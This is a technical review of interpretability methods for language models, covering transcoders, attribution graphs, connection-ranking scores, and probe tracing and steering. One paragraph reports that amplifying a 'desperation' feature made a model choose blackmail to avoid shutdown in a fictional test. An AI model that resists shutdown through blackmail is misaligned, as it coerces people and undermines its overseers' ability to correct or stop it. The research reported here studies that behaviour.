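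The figures for ResNet-50 don't transfer directly to SAE features either. A channel with a low activation still passes a value to the next layer, whereas an SAE feature below its threshold adds nothing to the reconstruction. Failures on inputs where the feature is inactive therefore matter less for explaining what the feature contributes than for explaining what would switch it on or what happens when an ablation switches it off.

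Oikarinen and Weng's warning applies most directly when a feature is only weakly active. The risk looks modest for the `'t` feature, because at lower activations it responds to misspellings such as "dont", where the frozen gradient points almost the same way as for "doesn't". The dictionary feature's weaker examples include other openings of a value, such as `="`, and across its full active range the projections no longer matched the ablations well. An explanation based on this feature's strongest examples would describe the dictionary case and could be wrong about the others.

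## Fixed connections between features in different layers

When researchers trace a feature back with a tangent, they may find hundreds of connections, and these may not hold on the next prompt. If each feature had only a few connections that stayed the same for every input, we could learn what drives it without choosing a prompt. Researchers have tried to find or create such connections by describing the activations in new coordinates, by replacing each MLP with a sparse model, and by penalising connections during training.

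### New coordinates for the same network

A matrix can be dense in one set of coordinates and sparse in another. The matrix from the earlier SVD example, with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), connects both inputs to both outputs. If we instead describe the input by its components along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first output depends only on the first component and the second output only on the second, so there are two connections instead of four.

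Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to whole networks in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They leave the network's computation unchanged and look for new coordinates in each layer, working backwards from the last. They run PCA on the layer's activations, drop the directions along which they hardly vary, and rescale the rest to have equal variance. For every input, they then compute the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients of the next layer's features with respect to these directions. They stack the Jacobians and apply SVD, which ranks directions by their average effect on the next layer. Finally, they drop the directions with almost no effect and use the others as the layer's features.

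The last step removes directions that PCA alone would rank highly because they vary a lot, but that do not affect the next layer. PRCA also accounted for the network's response, but its target was the logit of one class, whereas here the targets are all the features in the next layer.

A nonlinear layer has different gradients on different inputs, so one basis may not suit them all. If half the inputs have the Jacobian above and the other half have one with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), SVD returns a compromise in which all four connections are present in both halves. Bushnaq and colleagues call their choice a guess at the best basis for the whole data set.

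A connection can be given a single strength by computing its attribution on every input and taking the root mean square over the data. The attributions are computed with integrated gradients, which average the gradient between zero and the actual activations. Because the strength is averaged over the data, it doesn't depend on the input, though the connection itself can still be stronger on some inputs than on others.

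The sparsity test used edge patching to set connections to zero, from weakest to strongest, until the network performed worse. PCA was the baseline.

Their first test network was a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained five copies from different random starting points. In the middle layer, they found about 14 PCA directions across the five copies that seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with 3 in the new basis. The new basis needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five copies, but across the MLP in only three. Its features were also no easier to interpret.

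The method did better on small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. Keeping just 25 connections between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 points of the original, although 3,600 connections are possible between the two hidden layers, which have 60 neurons each. In every layer, one direction carried most of the distinction between animals and vehicles, whereas PCA spread it over several directions. When the researchers set one such direction to its average value for the image's true category, animal or vehicle, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. The later computation therefore uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles, although the gain comes from giving the network part of the answer.

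These networks were poor classifiers, and the method's success did not carry over to language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions mostly tracked a token's position in the text, and a random selection of the others had no clear meaning. Even when the researchers allowed the model's prediction loss to rise by 0.1, which they call a relatively large increase, they had to keep between 5 and 20 per cent of the connections, and PCA did almost as well. With 768 directions on each side, 5 per cent is nearly 30,000 connections. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on simple stories, the new basis was consistently sparser than PCA across the attention and MLP layers, but its features were no more interpretable.

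Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models represent more features than a layer has dimensions. If so, changing the coordinates can't separate them all, because a layer with 768 dimensions has only 768 coordinates.

### A sparse model in place of the MLP

A transcoder is a wide MLP trained to produce the same output as the original MLP while using few of its hidden units at a time. It can have many more features than the layer has dimensions. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced a method for tracing features through transcoders.

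Feature i has a read direction eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a write direction dᵢ. If x is the MLP's input, the feature's activation is

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and the transcoder's output is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a constant vector. Training minimises

|MLP(x) − transcoder(x)|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Now take a feature j in the transcoder of a later layer. It reads the residual stream, which contains the earlier MLP's output. The transcoder approximates that output by a sum of terms zᵢdᵢ, so the contribution of feature i is

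eⱼ · (zᵢdᵢ) = zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the input, while the connection weight dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the trained transcoders. This is the same split as for ordinary neurons. An SAE feature on an MLP's output doesn't allow it, because its read direction at the MLP's input changes from prompt to prompt. (The formula omits the normalisation scale.)

If the signal travels from another token through an attention head, the contribution becomes

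attention weight × zᵢ × (dᵢ · Vᵀeⱼ)

where V is the head's matrix. The last factor is still fixed, but the attention weight has to be frozen at its value on the current input.

We can use fixed connections to answer questions that we can't answer by testing one prompt. Suppose patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. We still wouldn't know whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether it could stay off for other inputs that contain a Polish surname. A ranked list of connection weights suggests which other features to check.

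These connections are useful only if the transcoder imitates the MLP well. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one MLP at a time in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B and measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. For the same number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on the MLP's output, and the advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, which may have made the SAEs perform worse. Replacing one MLP at a time also doesn't show how errors add up along a chain of features that crosses several MLPs.

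The transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as those of SAEs. Without knowing which method had produced each feature, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

The researchers also tried to work out what some features do without reading any text that activates them. For feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they traced one activation back to earlier features and looked up which tokens would excite each one. The current token seemed to be a semicolon, and earlier tokens appeared to include an opening bracket, a surname and a year such as 1973, so they guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. The most activating passages included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". A correct prediction about unseen text is better evidence than an explanation written after reading the examples, but they studied only a few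 features this way.

### How GPT-2 small picks a later year

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small usually completes the year with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to the MLP in layer 10 and examined its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues later repeated the analysis with a transcoder, using all 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit starting year.

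The researchers traced the output on one prompt back to features in layer 10, which received information about the starting year through attention head 1 in layer 9. They then took the layer-10 features that varied most over the 100 prompts and ranked the first layer's features by the strength of their fixed connections to these layer-10 features through that head. Features for two-digit numbers ranked among the highest, even though only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. Each of the three most variable layer-10 features responded to a range of starting years and raised the logits of the years that follow.

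To test how many features the behaviour needs, the researchers kept the k most variable features in layer 10 and set the others to zero. They did the same with the original neurons. They measured performance as the probability the model gave to valid years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones. With fewer than 24 units kept, features did better than neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance.

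The 24th feature, number 5315, caused a sharp drop, possibly because it raises the logits of all the years by similar amounts. The researchers also plotted the results without this feature, but they identified it only after seeing the drop. Even the complete transcoder did worse than the original MLP. The ablation shows that a few layer-10 features are nearly sufficient for the task, but it doesn't test the traced connections that feed them.

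### Features that write to several layers

If each layer has its own transcoder, a computation that spans many layers becomes a long chain of features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) shortened these chains with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can help reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and every later one, with a separate write direction for each layer.

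For an earlier feature in layer 3 and a later one in layer 6, the connection weight is therefore

w = (d₃ + d₄ + d₅) · e

where d₃, d₄ and d₅ are the earlier feature's write directions in those layers and e is the later feature's read direction. The write directions for layer 6 and beyond don't appear, because the later feature has already read the stream by then.

The Anthropic researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million features respectively. They ran the 18-layer model with all its MLPs replaced by the transcoder, so that errors could accumulate. To keep easy tokens from inflating the results, they tested it on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of cases. Cross-layer transcoders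 did better on this test than separate transcoders for each layer.

A feature that writes to several layers can also hide a step in the model's computation. Suppose one neuron activates another in the next layer, and the second neuron produces part of that layer's output. A cross-layer feature could reproduce both neurons' outputs by writing to both layers directly. The outputs would be right, but the explanation would miss that the second neuron depends on the first, so a good reconstruction can't rule out this error.

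A model whose predictions differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's reconstruction errors back in. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values on that prompt. The resulting model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly.

They draw this corrected model as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. An edge from one feature to another has the value

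earlier feature's activation × connection weight on this prompt

The weight between two features on a given prompt includes the direct path and all the frozen paths through attention. A later feature's input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges plus any constant bias. Researchers can trace a graph back from any read direction, including a linear probe's, but the graphs described here start from output tokens.

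Even a transcoder that always returned zero would give an exact match, because the error nodes would then supply the MLPs' entire output, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph does not explain whatever passes through them. The share of a behaviour that passes through features is therefore more informative than the match.

Each token has about a hundred active features, and the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. The researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so they group similar ones by hand.

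The linear edges also limit what a feature can compute in one step. In a graph for addition, suppose a feature receives one contribution from each of the two numbers, and write f(1, 4) for its input when the numbers are 1 and 4. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature fires on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, at least one term on the right must also exceed its threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" would thus fire wrongly on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model needs features in between that respond to particular pairs, and Ameisen and colleagues found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One fires when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9.

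### Testing the graphs by intervention

To check a graph, the researchers changed a group of features in the original model and measured the effect on later features and on the answer. They usually set each activation to the negative of its original value, a stronger change than ablation.

For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing the features on either path greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the features on the other path, as we would expect if the paths run in parallel.

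Another graph traces how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Suppressing the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" weakened later features that promote "DA". The word "National" had very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because the attention weights are frozen.

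For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the second number's 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph showed the two paths correctly but couldn't be used to predict the exact answer.

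Ameisen and colleagues report that the intervention results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. This test is easier to pass than an ordinary ablation because the researchers kept attention weights fixed, which excluded effects that the graph also omits. For each group in the acronym experiment, they also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the answer. The experiments support the direction of the main edges more than their size.

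Neuronpedia reports that teams from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended attribution graphs. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies a cross-layer transcoder to the task of picking a later year.

### Strong connections between features that never meet

An attribution graph describes only one prompt. To describe a feature across all prompts, researchers would like to rank its fixed connection weights, but many of the largest, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", have no role in the model. These weights come from interference, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as what a readout along one feature's direction picks up from other features with overlapping directions.

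Suppose a later feature, the target, is weakly active on 8 per cent of tokens, with activation 1, and strongly active on 2 per cent, with activation 11. Three earlier features, P, Q and R, have activation 2 whenever they are on. P has a connection weight of 0.8 to the target, while Q and R each have a weight of 0.3. Q is on whenever the target is strongly active, and R is on whenever the target is weakly active. Ranking by connection weight puts P first, even though P is never on while the target is active and so never contributes to its activation.

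Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the connection weight w by a measure of how often the two features are active together. If s is the earlier feature's activation and t is the target's, the two versions they give are

expected residual attribution (ERA) = w × average of s, counting s as zero when t is zero

target-weighted ERA (TWERA) = w × average of st / average of t

| Earlier feature | Connection weight | When it is active | ERA | TWERA |
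|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | Never with the target | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.3 | When the target is strong | 0.012 | 0.44 |
| R | 0.3 | When the target is weak | 0.048 | 0.16 |

Both corrections remove P. ERA ranks R above Q because the target is weakly active more often, while TWERA gives more weight to strong activations. Ameisen and colleagues prefer TWERA because a feature's weak activations often have mixed meanings.

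One test of TWERA used a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of this feature's largest raw connections were to features with no clear link to games. When the connections were ranked by TWERA instead, many more of the largest made sense. A feature for "Ultimate frisbee" was near the top of both rankings.

The correction gives some tiny connection weights high scores because both features are active so often. It also covers only the direct route through the residual stream, and it can miss inhibition completely. If an earlier feature has a weight of −0.8 and always switches the target off, then s and t are never positive together and both scores are zero. P would get the same score, even though the inhibitory connection determines when the target fires and the other may do nothing.

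Attention can also make a large direct connection misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a feature that fires on new lines in computer code. Its largest positive connections come from token positions, but positions also make almost opposite contributions through attention. The two add up to a nearly constant amount, so the feature depends less on a token's position than those connections suggest.

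Many connections remain after removing interference, even in that one-layer model. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. The researchers estimated how much each connection changes the output probabilities and removed those with the least effect first. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01. Removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1, but still left about 50 million connections. Keeping only 1 per cent significantly damaged the model's predictions.

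Nearly half of the connections in a random sample lowered the loss on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers therefore doubt that a better way of ranking connections would make the model much sparser. They suspect that greater sparsity requires a different set of features.

### Training with fewer connections

Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders are trained to find features with few connections. The transcoder multiplies each connection weight by a mask value of 0 or 1. A mask value of 0 removes the connection on every input, so researchers don't have to choose a threshold for removing weak connections after training.

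Mask values can only be 0 or 1, so they have no useful gradient. During training, each one is therefore stored as a continuous number, which is rounded for the forward pass and updated as if it had not been rounded. A penalty on the mask removes connections that do little to improve the reconstruction. Unlike the scores based on joint activity, this method can keep inhibitory connections, because removing a connection with a weight of −0.8 would make the target feature fire when it shouldn't.

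The method's developer tested it on Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. The system combines cross-layer transcoders with SAEs for the attention outputs. During training, it runs in two modes at once. In the ordinary mode, each feature reads the original model's activations. In the sparse mode, each feature reads only the contributions of the earlier features it is still connected to, plus the first layer's input. Both modes use the original model's attention weights and normalisation scales.

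Allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error until it levelled off above that of ordinary transcoders and SAEs. Masking therefore accounts for only part of the loss in accuracy. The sparse mode leaves out the reconstruction errors that an attribution graph would add back, so each layer's errors carry over to the next even when no connection is masked.

In the run that the researcher examined most closely, a typical feature had about 100 connections. Many features and connections seemed to make sense, such as a feature for function definitions in code, but others had no discernible pattern. Most features never became active, a problem that also affected the ordinary versions trained for comparison. The researcher doubted that the masks gave much more insight than the largest connection weights of standard SAEs would have, but did not test this. The researcher also did not intervene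 on the original model to see whether the remaining connections matter there.

Part of the difficulty is that a dictionary may contain separate features for elephants, lizards and cats when a later feature depends only on whether something is an animal. The later feature then needs a connection to each of them. A weak sparsity penalty leaves many connections, but one that is too strong could delete useful ones. Training for sparsity can also produce misleading explanations. *Characterizing interference weights* cites Drori's replication of work on transformers with mostly zero weights. The replication found that the small, readable circuits extracted from these transformers can misrepresent the model's computation.

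### Predicting a feature's effect from its connections

Connections can also help in the other direction, when a researcher wants to predict what a known earlier feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026). They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two similar features active on "green". Both fired on text about the colour and directly promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

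Ranked by TWERA, the strongest connections from the feature with no effect were to later features for colour codes such as `#6dbe5b`. The other feature connected most strongly to later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that the first feature would affect the answer if the question were about a colour code. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from `00FF00` to `0000FF`, which is blue.

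They then collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike, but suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one with the effect, and varied the information it received. The score is

(rank given to the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

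so 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus its strongest later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, the improvement from the first row to the last would move the correct feature from an average rank of about 2.4 to about 2.1. Later connections helped more than promoted tokens, but the predictions were still poor. The researchers had selected features with similar descriptions, so the first two scores were likely to be close to chance. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only ten groups and no error ranges. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

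The same approach picked out one feature among several related to desperation. Only this feature had connections to features that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others led to features about discussing it. The test was a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Of the candidate features, only the selected one made the model choose blackmail when amplified. This shows that amplifying the feature can cause blackmail, but not that the feature would be the cause if the model blackmailed someone without intervention.

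## Which earlier features produce a linear probe's score

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) introduce Concept-Targeted Attribution, which starts an attribution graph from a linear probe. Attribution graphs usually start from an output token, so they can miss anything a model represents but doesn't express in its next word. For example, a prompt might quote an abusive message from a harassment report and continue with "The platform", and the model might predict "removed". A graph for "removed" traces that word's logit and need not show how the model detected the abuse.

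A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Its weight vector θ serves as a read direction, and its score for the residual stream x at one layer is

S = θ · x

Apart from the final normalisation, a logit is also a dot product with a fixed direction, so researchers can build the graph and compute each feature's contribution as before, changing only the direction and the layer where they read it.

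Palit and colleagues applied the method to two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, replacing their MLPs with cross-layer transcoders. They froze the attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP nonlinearities, and kept the features that together accounted for 80 per cent of the effect on the target.

### Choosing the direction and the layer

The researchers trained probes for four concepts, using 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples of each. For toxicity, they contrasted offensive sentences with polite rewordings; for sentiment, positive with negative film reviews; for reasoning, questions that need several facts with questions that need one; and for truthfulness, true with false statements.

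Each probe's direction is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones, scaled to length 1. However, the researchers measured the probes' accuracy with a different direction, corrected for variation within each class. Tracing the two directions back can identify different earlier features. In the heartbeat example, if the classes differ only in the signal, the difference in means points along the pattern (1, 0), while the best classifier uses the weights (1, −1). An earlier feature that adds the heartbeat d to both sensors contributes d to the difference-in-means score and nothing to the classifier's score. A graph for the difference in means can therefore include features that the more accurate probe would cancel out.

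Palit and colleagues separated the concepts using Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction its projections onto the preceding ones. For example, if the first direction is (1, 0) and the second is (0.6, 0.8), subtracting 0.6 times the first from the second leaves (0, 0.8), which is at right angles to the first. Afterwards, no two concept directions had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.069. The procedure would make any directions orthogonal, though the researchers take the result as evidence that the model itself keeps the concepts nearly orthogonal. Even without orthogonalisation, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream would typically have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

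A probe can be accurate at a layer that merely carries information written much earlier. Palit and colleagues therefore chose the layer where the average score on positive examples rises most steeply and accuracy is close to its peak. They call this layer the belief point and interpret it as the place where the model forms the concept. But the score also rises if the residual stream vector simply gets longer. Their toxicity results also don't fit this interpretation well, because the belief point for toxicity in Gemma is layer 22, while a probe can already detect toxicity in the early layers.

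### Removing features found by one graph but not the other

For each prompt, the researchers built one graph for the probe's score and another for the most likely next token. They then ablated the features found only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, or in both, using 50 prompts per concept. The table gives the average probe score after each ablation and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose top token changed.

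| Model and concept | Layer | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 22 | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 21 | 28.31 | −12.11 (0%) | 28.70 (100%) | 0.57 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | 15 | −21.44 | −16.39 (0%) | −20.91 (92%) | −11.24 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 14 | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |
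| Llama, toxicity | 14 | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment | 15 | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning | 9 | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

The result is clearest for toxicity in Gemma. Ablating about 190 probe-only features lowers the probe's score by 60 per cent without changing any top token. Ablating about 347 token-only features changes every top token but lowers the score by less than 1 per cent.

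Truthfulness fits the pattern less well. In Gemma, ablating the probe-only features removes 29 per cent of the score and changes a quarter of the top tokens, while ablating the shared features removes 93 per cent of the score. In Llama, the probe-only features number only about 11 and have almost no effect on the score. The probe at that layer is 55.2 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing, so there was little to trace.

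Some of the other scores are also hard to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, where the prompts were negative reviews, the ablation moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a move towards zero, but the score went well past it. For reasoning in Gemma, every prompt had a negative score, which they interpret as a sign that the concept was absent. But the probe's threshold is halfway between the two classes' average scores, so a prompt with a negative score was not necessarily classified as negative.

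Palit and colleagues conclude that a model represents a concept and chooses its next word through separate sets of features. The ablations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. A feature counts as probe-only because it is missing from the token graph, usually because its estimated effect on the token was small. If the estimates are accurate, ablating these features should rarely change the token. The experiment is therefore a good test of the attributions, but selecting features this way makes a separation likely in advance. The graphs also overlap considerably. In Gemma, 46 to 60 per cent of the features in the probe graphs also appear in the token graphs.

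The results for token-only features also depend on where those features are, since a feature in a layer after the probe cannot affect the probe's score. The study doesn't report how many token-only features come after the probe, but for truthfulness in Llama most of them probably do, since the probe reads layer 1. This is mostly not a problem for sentiment in Llama, where the probe reads the last layer and the score still hardly changed. The researchers also didn't ablate equally large random sets of features, so removing any 300 or more active features might have changed most top tokens.

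### What the toxicity probe detects

Tracing a probe's score to earlier features can show what the probe has learned. Two first-layer features did most to predict the score of Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe. One fires on insults about mental capacity and the other on expletives and slurs. The researchers had paired each offensive sentence with a polite rewording, hoping the probe would detect harmful intent instead of keywords. But the rewordings remove the offensive words, so the probe can separate the pairs by vocabulary alone.

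The description of the second feature is probably incomplete. The same feature was the strongest predictor of the sentiment score, appearing in 87 of 100 prompts, and was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. For that score, Palit and colleagues describe it as a marker of film-review style. For reasoning, one feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no simple factual ones. But it fires on comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may reflect how the questions were worded more than how much reasoning they needed.

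These findings matter when people act on a probe's output, as with a toxicity filter, even if the language model never uses the probe's direction. Marks and colleagues used similar information to correct a classifier built on a language model. They trained it to identify professions from texts in which gender predicted profession perfectly, then ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance.

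### Predicting accuracy from the shape of the graph

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a probe's graph predicts the probe's accuracy. For each combination of concept and layer in Gemma, they averaged 35 graph properties, such as connection density and how much influence is concentrated in a few features, over 100 graphs. They then trained regression models on some of these combinations and tested them on others.

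| Predictor | Spearman correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy at that layer | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Linear (ridge) regression on the graph | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Gradient-boosted trees on the graph | 0.91 | 0.84 |

A Spearman correlation of 1 means that the predicted ranking is perfect, and an R² of 0 means that the predictions are no better than always predicting the average. The trees do very well, but the roughly 100 data points come from only four concepts. The graphs of neighbouring layers also overlap by about 90 per cent from the middle of the model onwards. When the researchers held out one layer, the training data usually included the layers next to it for the same concept.

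The trees could estimate a probe's accuracy by interpolating between nearby layers for the same concept, because the graph may reveal both the layer and the concept. Deeper layers have more features below them, and prompts from different data sets differ in length and style. The layer baseline does not control for this because it uses only depth. A better baseline would use the concept and layer together. When the task is to predict how far accuracy is above or below the concept's average, the layer baseline's correlation rises to 0.59, though the trees still reach 0.93.

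Predicting accuracy for a concept left out of training is a stricter test. In Gemma, the correlations were between 0.93 and 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. In Llama, correlations for held-out concepts ranged from −0.74 to 0.48, so accurate probes for different concepts did not reliably have graphs of the same shape.

### Whether the model uses the probe's direction

Even a correct and complete trace of what feeds a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the probed direction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with three inputs, i, j and k. One hidden unit computes i + j, another computes i + j + k, and a third computes k, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first unit can recover i + j perfectly, and tracing its score leads to i and j. But setting that unit to zero never changes the output, even though it changes the probe's score.

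The toxicity result in Gemma may mean that the model doesn't use the direction, but there are other possible explanations. The remaining score of 41.28 may still be large enough for later layers to use. The direction may also affect less likely tokens, or words later in the text. The most likely word after a complete sentence doesn't have to depend on whether the sentence was offensive, so the top token is a poor measure of whether the model uses a representation of toxicity.

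A better test changes the model's activations along the probe's direction during a task whose answer should depend on the concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with prompts that ask whether a statement is true. They computed a truth direction from statements about cities and their negations, then added it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish words. This scored 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. Subtracting the direction from the activations on true statements scored 0.97. *MURANO* (2026) reports a close replication, with scores of 0.88 and 0.98.

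Palit and colleagues chose the difference in means because a similarly accurate probe trained by logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52. Later evidence for this choice is mixed. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that changed behaviour most were closer to the difference in means than the best probes were. But in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the difference in means had the weakest causal effect of the probes tested.

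Adding a direction can also change a model's answer for a reason other than truth. Marks and Tegmark computed another direction from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It predicted truth poorly on many data sets, but adding or subtracting it still gave scores of 0.70 and 0.54. True statements about Spanish words tend to be likely text, so the model's answers may depend partly on how plausible a statement sounds.

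Researchers can test whether the model needs a direction by removing it. For a direction θ of length 1, the intervention in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) is

x′ = x − ((x − μ) · θ)θ

where μ is the average activation. This sets the score to its average and leaves everything at right angles to θ unchanged. A random direction, scaled to produce an equally large change, can serve as a control.

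In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true, then removed a truth direction from layer 20. This changed the answer for 18.1 per cent of statements, so the model does use something along that direction. They also ablated sets of 16 SAE features, chosen in different ways, from the same layer.

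| How the features were chosen | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High connection weight to the probe and high gradient for the answer | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Connection weight to the probe alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient for the answer alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Contribution was a much better guide than connection weight because it takes into account how active each feature is. Tiwari and colleagues argue that the features in the second row account for two-thirds of the direction's effect on the answers, but ablating them changed the probe's score by only 5 per cent, so most of their effect on the answers probably reached the output through other directions. Nearly all the changed answers in this row went from "True" to "False", whichever was correct. The study covers one model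 and one layer.

Researchers could test whether traced features affect the output through the probe's direction, θ, by ablating the features and then restoring only the probe's score. In Gemma, ablating the probe-only features for truthfulness lowered the score by an average of 12.03 and changed 25 per cent of the top tokens. For each prompt, researchers could keep those features off and add back the lost amount along θ. If this restored the original tokens and adding an equally long vector in a random direction did not, that would be good evidence that the features affect those tokens through θ. If the tokens stayed changed, the features would probably be affecting them by another route.

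## Tracing behaviour in Llama 3.1 to individual neurons

In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of SAE features, without training any extra model. Many researchers have concluded that circuits of neurons would be too large to be useful, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues think neurons did badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had counted the wrong units as neurons and ranked them with a weaker attribution method.

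### Neurons and output coordinates

An MLP multiplies its neurons' activations, a, by an output matrix W and adds the result, Wa, to the residual stream. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a has 14,336 entries and Wa has 4,096. Earlier studies often used the entries of Wa as the "neurons" to compare with SAE features.

These output coordinates have no special role in the model. If we rotate a two-dimensional residual stream by 45 degrees and adjust every matrix that writes to it or reads from it, the vector (1, 1) becomes (0, 1.41). A property that took up two coordinates now takes up one, but every later layer computes the same values as before, so the model's predictions don't change.

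We can't rotate the neurons in the same way because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the computation depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. This makes training more likely to align useful properties with them, but doesn't guarantee it.

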